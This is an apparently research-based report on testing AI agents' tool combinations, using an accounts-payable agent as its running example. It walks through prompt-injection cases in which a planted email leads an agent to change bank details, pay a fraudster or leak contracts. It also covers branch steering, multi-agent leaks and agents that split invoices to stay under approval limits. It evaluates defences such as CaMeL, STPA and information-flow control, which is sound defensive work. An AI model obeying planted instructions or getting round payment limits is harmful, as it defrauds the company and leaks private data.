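| Lin and colleagues | Five agents with invented data | Route between tools | 32.5% overshared | Requests written to trigger each route |
| Feng and colleagues | Four agent products | Attack | 93.9% succeeded | No separate test of the parts |

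Averaging these results would be meaningless because each row counts something different. The 4 per cent and 93.9 per cent figures don't conflict, because most pairs of tools could be harmless while a determined attacker still succeeded against nearly every agent. The attacker needs only one dangerous combination and can look for it.

Most of the researchers also had an incentive to find dangerous combinations. They were introducing new methods for detecting them, and a method that found none would have been hard to publish. Wang and colleagues deserve more trust on this point than most, because they audited their own headline figure and cut it by about four fifths.

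### What these studies leave unmeasured

None of these studies measured how many dangerous agents a company would avoid by testing the parts well, but there are signs that the number could be large. Wang and colleagues downloaded 1,520 skills, which form about 1.15 million pairs. In 82 per cent of those pairs, the scanner had flagged at least one skill on its own. A company that refused every flagged skill would never install those pairs, but it would also lose more than half of the registry, including many skills flagged by mistake.

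The result would depend heavily on the scanner. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) compares reports from two scanners that ClawHub uses to check individual skills. One found high-risk problems in 50.4 per cent of skills and the other in 28.0 per cent. Two companies using different scanners could both say they had tested every component and still end up with very different sets of tools.

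The studies also don't measure how often an agent causes harm through a combination of its parts after every part has passed acceptance, which is the figure a buyer most needs. To measure it, researchers would have to follow a large group of working agents and obtain the test records for every part. If 300 agents whose parts had all passed ran for a year without such a failure, the researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that the yearly rate was below 1 per cent. With 30 agents, they could rule out only rates above roughly 10 per cent.

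They would also need a reliable way to notice failures. A survey of known incidents would have counted the agents in the PixelLeak case as safe until someone found the screenshots in public.

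## When is testing the parts enough?

Without a published failure rate, a buyer has to judge from an agent's design whether component tests are enough. Component tests let a tester try a payment tool with thousands of amounts in a few minutes, and the results hold for every agent that uses the tool. Better components would also remove many combined risks. For example, Wu and colleagues advised developers to restrict the last tool in a dangerous chain, which blocks every chain that ends there.

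Component tests are enough for some agents. If the manufacturer wanted only an assistant that looks up contracts for staff who may read all of them, tool B would be the agent's only tool, so its output could not cause harm through another tool. Component tests can also rule out a particular harm if one tool prevents it whatever the other tools do. Suppose tool D blocked payment to a changed account until a clerk confirmed the change. A fraudster's email could still alter the supplier's record, but the payment would wait for the clerk.

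### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Most tools are safe only in suitable surroundings. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have handled such parts with assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer writes down what each part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. The engineer tests or proves each guarantee separately, then checks that something in the system supplies every assumption. With two parts, M and N, the argument runs:

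1. M guarantees a result G if assumption A holds.
2. N guarantees A in any surroundings.
3. Therefore M and N together guarantee G.

Nobody has to test M and N together. But if N's guarantee also depended on M's, the argument would be circular and would need further conditions.

The payment fraud shows where this reasoning fails for an agent:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | Nothing | Passes on each email as it arrived |
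| Tool C | The caller has confirmed the new account number | Writes that number in the right record |
| Tool D | The account in the record belongs to the supplier | Pays that account, up to $10,000 |
| Model | Nothing | Nothing an engineer can rely on |

Whether tool D's assumption holds depends on tool C, and whether tool C's assumption holds depends on its caller. In a conventional program, the caller might be a form that a clerk fills in after phoning the supplier. In the agent, the caller is the model, which can pass any tool's output to any other tool. The five tools allow 20 such routes. The manufacturer's component tests checked the tools' guarantees but covered none of these routes, and nobody wrote down the tools' assumptions.

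Spera (2026) points out in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that unsafe combinations can arise even when every component meets its guarantee. Assume-guarantee reasoning also proves only the properties someone chose beforehand. An engineer who considered payments but not confidentiality could complete the argument and still miss the leak of contract terms.

Component tests are informative only if designers limit the routes between tools. Wang and colleagues assumed that all of an agent's skills share one session, and note that isolation and narrower permissions can reduce the risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security rules outside it. Isolation alone is not enough, because it controls which information an agent can reach but not what the agent does with it.

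### A planner that never reads untrusted content

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. One plans the job and never reads untrusted content. The other reads that content but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. It might handle an invoice like this:

1. A member of staff asks the agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest email.
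2. The planning model reads only this request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier and makes the payment.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the planner.
4. The reading model extracts the amount. A planted instruction could make it return a false amount, but could not make it call a tool.
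5. The interpreter checks each tool call against the company's policies before allowing it.

If the email says to change the supplier's bank details, nothing happens, because the planner finished the program before the interpreter opened the email. Researchers call this control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted instructions determine which tool calls the agent can make.

CaMeL's main drawback is that it leaves more tasks unfinished. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that it completed 77 per cent of tasks under attack, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as office work and banking. It also used about 2.8 times as much text, which makes each task more expensive.

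The loss can be much greater when an agent has to change its plan during a task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 such tasks, all of which also require the agent to follow helpful instructions it finds in outside content, such as a website or an email. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, those models completed between 10 and 60 per cent. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so CaMeL's score of 77 per cent there is a poor guide to open-ended work such as price disputes, though it is more relevant to routine work such as invoices.

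CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Some agents, such as Microsoft's payables agent, work through screens rather than tools with fixed inputs. Their planner must prepare for every screen that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a planner in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* and kept up to 57 per cent of leading models' normal performance. They also describe Fides, a related design that plans one action at a time while hiding the tools' outputs from the planner. Both designs perform poorly when untrusted content determines what the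 agent needs to do.

An attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and demonstrated it with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the advertisement. Similarly, if the payables plan includes calling tool C whenever an email reports a change of bank, a fraudster can trigger that call by sending such an email.

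### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL therefore also tracks the data. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, then uses the labels to decide whether a tool may receive the value. If a contract's label limited it to company staff and one supplier, for example, the interpreter would block the agent from sending it to another supplier, whether a stranger had asked for it or the agent had made a mistake.

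*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If a possible path breaks a rule, the checker reports that path and the planner can try to repair it. One of the paper's example rules forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The manufacturer couldn't use this rule unchanged, because suppliers state the amounts in their emails. It would need to take the amount from a trusted source, such as its own purchase order, or ask a clerk to approve it.

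Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, track data without fixing the order of the agent's actions. Before a tool changes anything or sends data out, ordinary software checks the sensitive values in the request, such as a payment's recipient. Depending on the task, a value may have to come from one of these sources:

- the user's own request
- a sender whom the user named and whose identity the email system has verified
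- a protected record, such as the log of the user's past payments.

This keeps the agent more useful. On the AgentDyn tasks, between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded across four models, and the agents completed up to 84 per cent as many tasks as they did without the defence. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent, and the share of tasks completed fell from 46.7 to 36.7 per cent.

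Narisetty and colleagues warn that most tests of such defences use a fixed list of attacks. Twelve earlier defences based on training or filtering had mostly looked strong in fixed tests, but attackers who adapted to them broke most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) have since tested ten defences with attacks that a model rewrites after each attempt. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. The same research group developed ROPE and *AutoDojo*, so an independent test of ROPE would be more convincing.

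Data tracking also depends on correct labels. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system will treat it as the employee's own words. A verified sender could be a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's mailbox. Even a correctly labelled value may be wrong, as when an honest supplier invoices for the wrong amount. *ConfGuard* (2026), which concerns agents for industrial maintenance, checks whether values are physically plausible and suggests combining this check with data tracking. A payables agent could similarly compare each invoice with the goods received.

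### Separate agents and the messages between them

A company can also divide the tools among several agents so that no single agent holds a minimal unsafe set. This gives little protection if the agents trust each other's messages, because together they still hold the whole set.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, with another agent coordinating them. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, but 12.9 per cent of attacks still succeeded on average across five models, and 36.1 per cent succeeded with GPT-4.1.

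Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the average to 0.2 per cent but did not eliminate the problem. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague, Julie. A database agent fetched the details, which included a planted instruction, and the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the messaging agent treated the whole request, including the untrusted data, as trusted instructions from its user. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

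Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that this weakness is general. If a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent, which is a normal request.

Their remedy splits each message into an instruction and data, and the receiving planner reads only the instruction. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With the remedy in place, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4 per cent. In the maintenance tasks, the remedy lowered scores by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. It covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, but the researchers have not extended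 it to agents that message each other freely or share a memory.

A typed hand-off is a simpler way to limit what one agent can pass to another. The sending agent fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a supplier number and an amount, and ordinary software rejects anything else. A field that accepts only a few digits keeps out instructions but not false amounts. Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't test typed forms separately, so their results don't show how much the forms would help.

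### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply, because a reviewer needs only a list of what the agent can do. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message could trick into forwarding private mail. A developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or require a person to check its drafts. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it could research something online, then lose its external connection before it opens internal systems.

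Meta's article reports no measurements of prevented attacks or lost tasks. Which tasks the agent loses depends on which property the developer removes. The payables agent has all three properties and cannot do its job without reading suppliers' emails, so the manufacturer would probably need a person to approve its payments and outgoing messages.

Critics doubt that people will check carefully before approving an agent's actions. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that approval shifts the burden to users. Adam and colleagues argue that permission prompts tire people and only work if they understand the consequences of each action. Meta accepts that a user might confirm a warning without reading it.

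The rule is also easy to oversimplify. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe". Meta's own text, however, excludes agents' mistakes and excessive privileges from the rule's scope. The coding agents in the PixelLeak case exposed internal screenshots without reading anything from a stranger, so two properties were enough to cause harm.

Whether the rule catches payment fraud depends on how a reviewer interprets it. Tools A, C and D together have all three properties if the payment system counts as sensitive, which is the natural reading of Meta's words. But a reviewer who thinks only of confidential files might count just two properties and approve the combination.

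### Two designs for the accounts-payable agent

The manufacturer could split four of its tools between two agents, giving A and E to an intake agent and B and D to a payment agent. Clerks would keep tool C and phone a supplier before changing its bank details. The intake agent would open one email per session and be able to reply only to that email's sender, because otherwise a stranger could ask it for another supplier's messages.

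The intake agent sends the payment agent a form containing only the supplier, invoice and purchase order numbers and the amount. The payment agent returns one of three codes, for paid, refused or needs a clerk. Contract terms cannot reach the intake agent through these codes, and neither agent can change a bank account. Several component tests then become more informative:

| Component test | What a pass leaves open in the original agent | What a pass supports in the divided design |
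|---|---|---|
| Tool D pays only the account in the supplier's record | The agent may have put a fraudster's account there | The money goes to an account that a clerk confirmed |
| Tool B returns the right contract | The agent may email it to a stranger | The contract stays with an agent that cannot send email |
| The form accepts only four numbers | The original agent has no form | A stranger's instructions cannot reach the payment agent through the form |

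These conclusions hold only if the agents have no other connection, such as a shared memory. The company would also have to check the live credentials, because the conclusion in the first row would fail if the payment agent could edit supplier records. A fraudster could still submit a false invoice, so the payment agent's software should compare each invoice with the purchase order and the goods received.

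Alternatively, the company could keep all five tools in one agent and track its data. The interpreter would let tool C use an account number only after a clerk had confirmed it, and would let tool E send contract terms only to people permitted by the contract's label. This design can handle more tasks, such as explaining a contract to the supplier who signed it.

Here, the company needs to test that tool A labels every email and attachment as untrusted, that tool B labels each contract with the right supplier's name, and that the interpreter refuses a call when a label is missing or wrong. A tester can do this without running the model, because the same checks apply whatever call the model requests. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's current interpreter can miss some indirect influences, such as when untrusted data determines which of two trusted values the program uses.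 The tests should include such cases.

Neither design necessarily stops an agent from asking a supplier to split a $14,000 invoice into two of $7,000, since both payments would go to the right supplier. Tool D could instead limit the total it pays each supplier in a week, and a component test could check that limit.

### What component tests do that system tests cannot

If a test of the whole agent ends with a wrong payment, the cause might be the model, the supplier lookup, the form or the payment tool. A tester can find the faulty part by giving each one the inputs recorded during the failed run. Without component tests, the integrator might rewrite the model's instructions when the fault is a misplaced decimal point in tool B.

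Component tests can also cover cases that rarely occur in a complete run. A system test using 300 past invoices would probably include none for $10,000.01, but a tester can send that amount directly to tool D. If a vendor updates the tool, the company can repeat the test in seconds and get a result that doesn't depend on the model's choices.

Some faults don't affect the agent's visible work. A tool that secretly reports file sizes to its developer still writes every file correctly, so a system test might never reveal this. Adam and colleagues propose analysing a tool's code to find everything it could do to files and networks, including actions that no test run triggers. The analysis also checks whether the tool's developer has added a control to limit each risky action, for example to one folder. Their prototype found actions without such controls in a real set of tools from an outside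 developer.

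## How can a whole permission set be checked before launch?

Component tests cover each tool separately, but a company can also examine the whole set before any trial run, on paper or with a program. A computer needs almost no time to work out everything a set of tools can reach. Writing the rules and specifying the forbidden outcomes is harder. Toxic flow analysis supplies ready-made patterns of harm, and a method from Microsoft combines the tools' security policies. Hazard analysis helps people find dangers that no rule covers yet.

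### Toxic flow analysis

A toxic flow is a harmful sequence of calls to tools that are each harmless on their own. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced a method of searching for these sequences. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes how the method works. A program first draws a graph of the possible flows between tools and labels each tool by how much to trust its output, how sensitive its data are and whether it can send data out. The program then searches the graph for dangerous sequences and scores them.

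Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists two patterns. A data leak needs tools that together supply the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. A destructive flow needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible harm, such as deleting a file or sending money.

The manufacturer's reviewers could label their five tools like this:

| Tool | Brings in untrusted content | Reveals private data | Sends data out | Does irreversible harm |
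|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads the supplier inbox | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B: looks up contracts and supplier records | No | Yes | No | No |
| C: edits supplier bank details | No | No | No | No, because it logs the old details |
| D: releases payments | No | No | No | Yes |
| E: sends email | No | No | Yes | No |

The search finds the leak of contract terms, which runs from A to B to E. It also finds a leak that the reviewers' five rules did not cover. The inbox contains every supplier's messages, so a stranger could use A and E alone to get another supplier's emails.

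The destructive pattern matches A and D, so the search flags the payment risk even though nothing confidential leaves the company. But this warning is less precise than the reviewers' rules, under which the fraud also needs tool C. If the company gave C back to its clerks, the fraud would no longer work, but the search would still flag A and D.

Both patterns begin with untrusted content, so they miss honest mistakes. An agent with only B and E would pass.

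In a single agent, the graph contains all 20 routes between the five tools, so the search only has to check which labels are present. The search becomes more useful when designers remove routes. In the design with separate intake and payment agents, a reviewer could focus on the form that connects them.

Snyk's Agent Scan automates the search. It finds the agents installed on a computer, starts their connectors, collects the tools' descriptions and sends them to Snyk for analysis. Starting a connector runs its code, so Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar ones in an isolated environment. Because the scanner works from descriptions, it could miss behavior that a tool's description leaves out.

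The consultancy Thoughtworks strongly encourages teams that work with agents to use the method, but its *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025, updated April 2026) still rates it "Assess", meaning worth exploring. Invariant Labs' announcement gives no error rate, so a buyer can't tell from it how many dangerous flows the search would miss.

### Combining the tools' policies

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method developed at Microsoft. Each tool has a six-part policy. Before a session starts, a program combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested and keeps the strictest value where they differ.

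| Part of the policy | What it records | Value for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool handles: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | The highest level of any tool |
| Transmission ban | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organisation | A ban on one tool applies to all |
| Flow direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it or works only internally | Outbound if any tool is outbound |
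| Network zones | Where the tool may run | Only the zones that every tool shares |
| Session limit | How long a session may last | The shortest limit |
| Security controls | Allow, Restrict or Deny for controls from a US government catalogue | Deny overrides Restrict, which overrides Allow |

The program rejects a set that combines an outbound tool with either a transmission ban or data classified as Confidential or above. It also rejects a set whose tools share no network zone. A further check rejects any set that combines an outbound tool, data classified above Public and a Deny on a control that governs data leaving the organisation.

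The method has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the set, so a Public web tool cannot join a set that includes a Confidential database. Taint mode drops this requirement. The web tool may process confidential data, but its output stays labelled Confidential, and the other checks still apply.

A set of three tools can fail a check that every pair passes. Suppose a company's network has finance, office and warehouse zones. One tool is allowed to run in finance and office, another in office and warehouse, and a third in finance and warehouse. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three. The program therefore has to combine the policies of all the tools in the set, not just check them in pairs.

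Schneider and colleagues say that only zones can cause this kind of failure, but their rules appear to allow another cause in taint mode. An example is a permission set with an outbound tool that handles Public data, an internal tool that handles Internal data, and an internal tool that handles Public data and has a Deny on data leaving the organisation. The full set meets all three conditions for rejection, but any pair of these tools lacks one of them.

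### Blocking rates and detection rates

Schneider and colleagues applied their method to a catalogue of 32 tools under 16 policies. They counted combinations of policies separately from combinations of tools because some tools share a policy.

| Combinations | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
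| Pairs of tools, in both orders | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These figures are blocking rates, the share of all possible combinations that the method rejects. The researchers did not independently decide which combinations were harmful, so they could not calculate a detection rate, the share of harmful combinations that the method catches. A high blocking rate alone does not show that a method is useful, because a program that rejected every combination would have a rate of 100 per cent.

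The blocking rate also depends heavily on how people label the tools, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs failed simply because the two policies had different classification levels. If all 16 policies had been Confidential and internal-only and had shared a zone, the method would have blocked no pairs. If people had spread them evenly over the four levels, it would have blocked at least 80 per cent.

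The catalogue contains no real example of three policies that fail only together. The published counts imply that, in both modes, every blocked triple contained a blocked pair. The higher rate for triples therefore shows only that a larger set has more chances to include a conflicting pair.

### The payables agent under these policies

The catalogue's database tool, which resembles the manufacturer's tool B, is labelled Confidential and internal-only. Its email tool, which resembles tool E, is labelled Internal and outbound. If B and E are given the same labels, the method rejects the leak set {A, B, E} in both modes, whatever label A has. Clearance mode rejects the set because E lacks clearance for B's data, and taint mode does so because the set combines confidential data with an outbound tool.

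The rejection is correct, but the same labels rule out far too much. The email policy has a Deny on data leaving the organisation, so it conflicts with all 15 other policies in the catalogue. A literal reading of the rules would rule out the email tool even on its own. The manufacturer could relax that Deny to Restrict and label the inbox Internal. If A had no Deny of its own, A and E could then work together, but B and E still could not. The agent could answer an email but couldn't look up a supplier's contract and discuss it with that supplier.

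The fraud set {A, C, D} is harder to judge. The catalogue has no inbox or payment tool, so the company has to choose the labels itself. Each of these choices is defensible:

| Labels for A, C and D | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| All Confidential and internal-only | Accepted | Accepted |
| A Internal, C and D Confidential, all internal-only | Rejected | Accepted |
| All Confidential, with D also outbound because it sends money out | Rejected | Rejected |

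In the first row, the agent can pay a fraudster without breaking any policy. In the second, clearance mode blocks the fraud by accident. It rejects the set because A may not handle confidential data, but the danger is that a stranger's text will influence C and D through A. Someone could fix this apparent fault by clearing A for confidential data, and the program would then accept the set. The third labelling blocks the fraud but also blocks all genuine payments by tool D, because confidential data and an outbound tool can never be combined.

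Schneider and colleagues prove that adding a tool can only preserve or tighten the combined policy, and conclude that a reviewer need only assess the new tool, not the whole set again. The fraud set is a counterexample. With the labels in the first row, adding D to A and C makes the policy no looser, but it lets the agent send money to the account that C has changed.

This happens because the method's classification levels concern confidentiality, or who may receive data. Payment fraud is a failure of integrity, which concerns who may influence an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and other works recommend controls on information flow, but a company has to check that those controls cover integrity as well as confidentiality.

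*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives each piece of data separate labels for the two. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use such labels in two rules:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may take an action with serious consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the decision or the inputs that need to be trusted.
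- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If the agent combines two documents, only people allowed to read both may receive the result.

The first rule stops the fraud regardless of the confidentiality labels, because text from A and anything the model derives from it are untrusted, so the agent cannot use them to call C. The second rule stops the leak.

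Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if it satisfies either rule, so data can reach unauthorised readers as long as no attacker influenced the decision (*Flowsh*, 2026). This is convenient when staff deliberately ask the agent to share something, but it also allows honest mistakes. An agent that picked the wrong contract while following a clerk's request would satisfy the first rule, so the manufacturer should always require the second rule for contracts.

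### Starting from losses

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, begins with the harm a company wants to prevent rather than with its tools. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, wrote a guide for people who use it on real projects. The method treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and software issue commands and receive feedback. Thomas (2020) divides it into four steps:

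1. Define the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to what.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would cause a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could happen.

Thomas (2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thrusters while the craft is still in the air. The same command is normal after landing, so its safety depends on when the computer sends it. The safety of a payment likewise depends on whose account is in the record.

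One line of an analysis for the payables agent might look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company's money goes to a fraudster |
| Hazard | A supplier's record contains an account the supplier does not own |
| Unsafe control action | The agent calls tool C before anyone has confirmed the new account with the supplier |
| How it could happen | A fraudster writes from an address that resembles the supplier's, and the agent accepts the request |
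| Constraint | Tool C refuses the change until a clerk records a call to the phone number already on file |

Reviewers often find constraints by inverting the hazards, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does for advanced AI systems. Here, inverting the hazard gives the constraint that every account in a supplier's record must belong to that supplier. The last row contains a version of this constraint that software can enforce.

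The reviewers then consider other ways each command could go wrong. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, lists commands that a controller omits, gives when it shouldn't, gives too early or too late, or continues for the wrong length of time. The payables agent might fail to record a genuine change of bank, so a payment goes to a closed account. It might also release a payment while a clerk is still checking the new details.

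STPA can also catch the agent that asks a supplier to split a $14,000 invoice into two. The unsafe action is releasing payments for one debt when their total exceeds the approval limit. The other two methods would miss this because neither adds payments together, though toxic flow analysis would already have flagged A and D for a different reason.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance call component-level analysis "insufficient" for agents. They recommend STPA, a version of it for security, and a related method for investigating incidents, but they give no figures on how many dangers STPA finds in AI agents.

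*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how STPA can provide the input for an automated check. In its example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user adds a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting but mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

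The researchers list the people the agent affects, what each of them values and how the agent could harm it. They turn the results into two rules. An email must not include information private to someone other than its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each participant. The second rule requires an action rather than forbidding one. The manufacturer could similarly require a notice to the supplier's old contact address after every change of bank details.

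Doshi and colleagues then wrote a simplified model of the agent in Alloy, a language and tool for checking designs. Alloy tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found one that leaked private data into an email when the rules were left out, but found no violation when they were included, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is good evidence about the modelled design, but a real tool could behave differently from its description in the model.

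STPA takes skilled people a long time, and they may still overlook a loss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls such methods labour-intensive and studies using a language model to help. That introduces new dangers. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. Doshi and colleagues recommend building agents for narrow tasks, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything. The payables agent has five tools and serves one department, so its reviewers could start with the two forbidden outcomes the managers have already written down.

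### What if the labels are wrong?

A program that searches for dangerous combinations relies on the tools being labeled correctly. If someone labels tool E as internal because staff mostly use it to email colleagues, both the toxic-flow search and Microsoft's method could miss the leak.

A check of the permission set can't rely on vendors' labels alone. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets vendors label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. These labels are optional, and the protocol's maintainers describe them as hints. A dishonest vendor can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. If a tool has no labels, the default is to treat it as able to change things, do damage and reach the outside world, but not every agent program applies these defaults strictly.

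The company can reduce this problem by setting the labels itself and enforcing them. If tool B's credential allows only reading, B cannot change a contract, regardless of its code or description. Network controls can also block a tool labeled internal from contacting outsiders. A component test can then check that these limits work.

Schneider and colleagues propose that tool developers write the policies, because they know their tools best, while a central security team sets minimum levels. Developers have a reason to choose permissive labels that keep their tools running, so somebody else should check the labels.

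In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a language model proposed labels and people corrected them. The main rule prevents unverified outside content from triggering moderately or highly sensitive actions that change something or run a program. With such labels and rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, while 39.1 per cent succeeded against an unprotected agent. This is encouraging evidence that good labels help, although it comes from a fixed set of attacks.

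### False alarms and blocked work

Even accurate labels can produce false alarms. *ToolGuardian* (2026) examined tools for risky combinations of capabilities. Its most thorough check rejected two harmless tools and restricted six more. One of the rejected tools, made for system administrators, could start other programs, run code and capture the screen. These abilities would worry any careful reviewer, but an administrator may need them.

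Fixing a false alarm can also reopen a danger. The tests in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* produced only two false alarms on ordinary tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The paper suggests removing the alarms by labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant instructions there. Letting a person approve the particular booking would be safer.

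Strict rules may also stop an agent from doing its job. Kolluri and colleagues cite losses of up to 30 per cent in task completion on AgentDojo. They argue that comparing protected and unprotected agents this way is unfair, because the protected agent must work without human approval while the unprotected one is allowed unlimited approvals. Most companies would not let an unprotected agent release payments without asking anyone.

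The losses can grow during a long job, because once an agent reads something confidential, everything it produces may be labelled confidential too. Computer scientists call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in more than 9,000 abstract tasks. Both dividing the tools among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to dedicated agents reduced the share of calls affected by a sensitive label.

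But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can message every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Some loss remained even when agents had exactly the direct connections each task needed. The researchers ran no language models, so their results show how labels spread under strict rules but don't measure how much useful work a real agent would lose.

Schneider and colleagues answer that wrongly blocking a job is less serious than wrongly allowing one, because staff can notice a blocked job and correct the policy, but they may be unable to undo a leak or recover a payment. Their program shows which policy caused each rejection. They also suggest dividing a long job into shorter sequences and checking each one separately. The difference in harm is a good argument for strict rules on irreversible actions, but a weaker one for routine work. If the program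 blocks hundreds of genuine invoices, staff may loosen labels to clear the queue.

Controlled exceptions can allow some of the work that the rules would otherwise block. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two kinds. Declassification permits a particular release of sensitive information, and endorsement lets the agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, a clerk could endorse a new account number after phoning the supplier. Tool C could then use the number, while the rest of the email would stay untrusted.

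Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that takes the rules into account when planning and requests approval only when it cannot show that an action complies. If a trustworthy email contains ten tasks, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than an earlier design, and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks when it could not ask for help.

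The researchers counted these interventions under harmless conditions and assumed that people would approve every necessary request. In an attack, a clerk who endorsed the whole email would also endorse any instruction hidden in it. The manufacturer should therefore limit endorsement to single values, such as an account number.

### Data the agent meets while running

A check before launch covers tools, but the danger may depend on which document a tool opens. The same tool might return a public price list in one session and a confidential contract in the next, and testers cannot predict which one the agent will need.

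The company could label B as Confidential in every session, but this would block harmless work with price lists. Alternatively, software can label each document when the agent opens it and check later calls against those labels. Invariant Labs designed toxic flow analysis to use records from working agents as well as the list of tools.

In one example of the second phase of Microsoft's method, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then looks up employees' salaries. The database tool is cleared for salaries, so the query succeeds, but the session becomes Confidential and can't return to a lower level. When the agent then tries to upload a file to an outside service, the software blocks the upload and ends the session. Schneider and colleagues demonstrate this phase with three scenarios, too few to estimate how often it would miss a leak or interrupt legitimate work.

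Ending a session midway can leave work unfinished. If the payables agent has paid an invoice but not yet recorded the payment elsewhere, a clerk will have to record it. The company therefore needs to plan for interrupted work before it turns on this kind of control.

Microsoft's run-time checks, like its classification levels, concern data leaving the organisation. They would not stop the payment fraud if the company had labelled tool D as internal. To stop it, the software would also have to track which values came from untrusted content, as CaMeL does.

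## What would acceptance criteria for the whole agent say?

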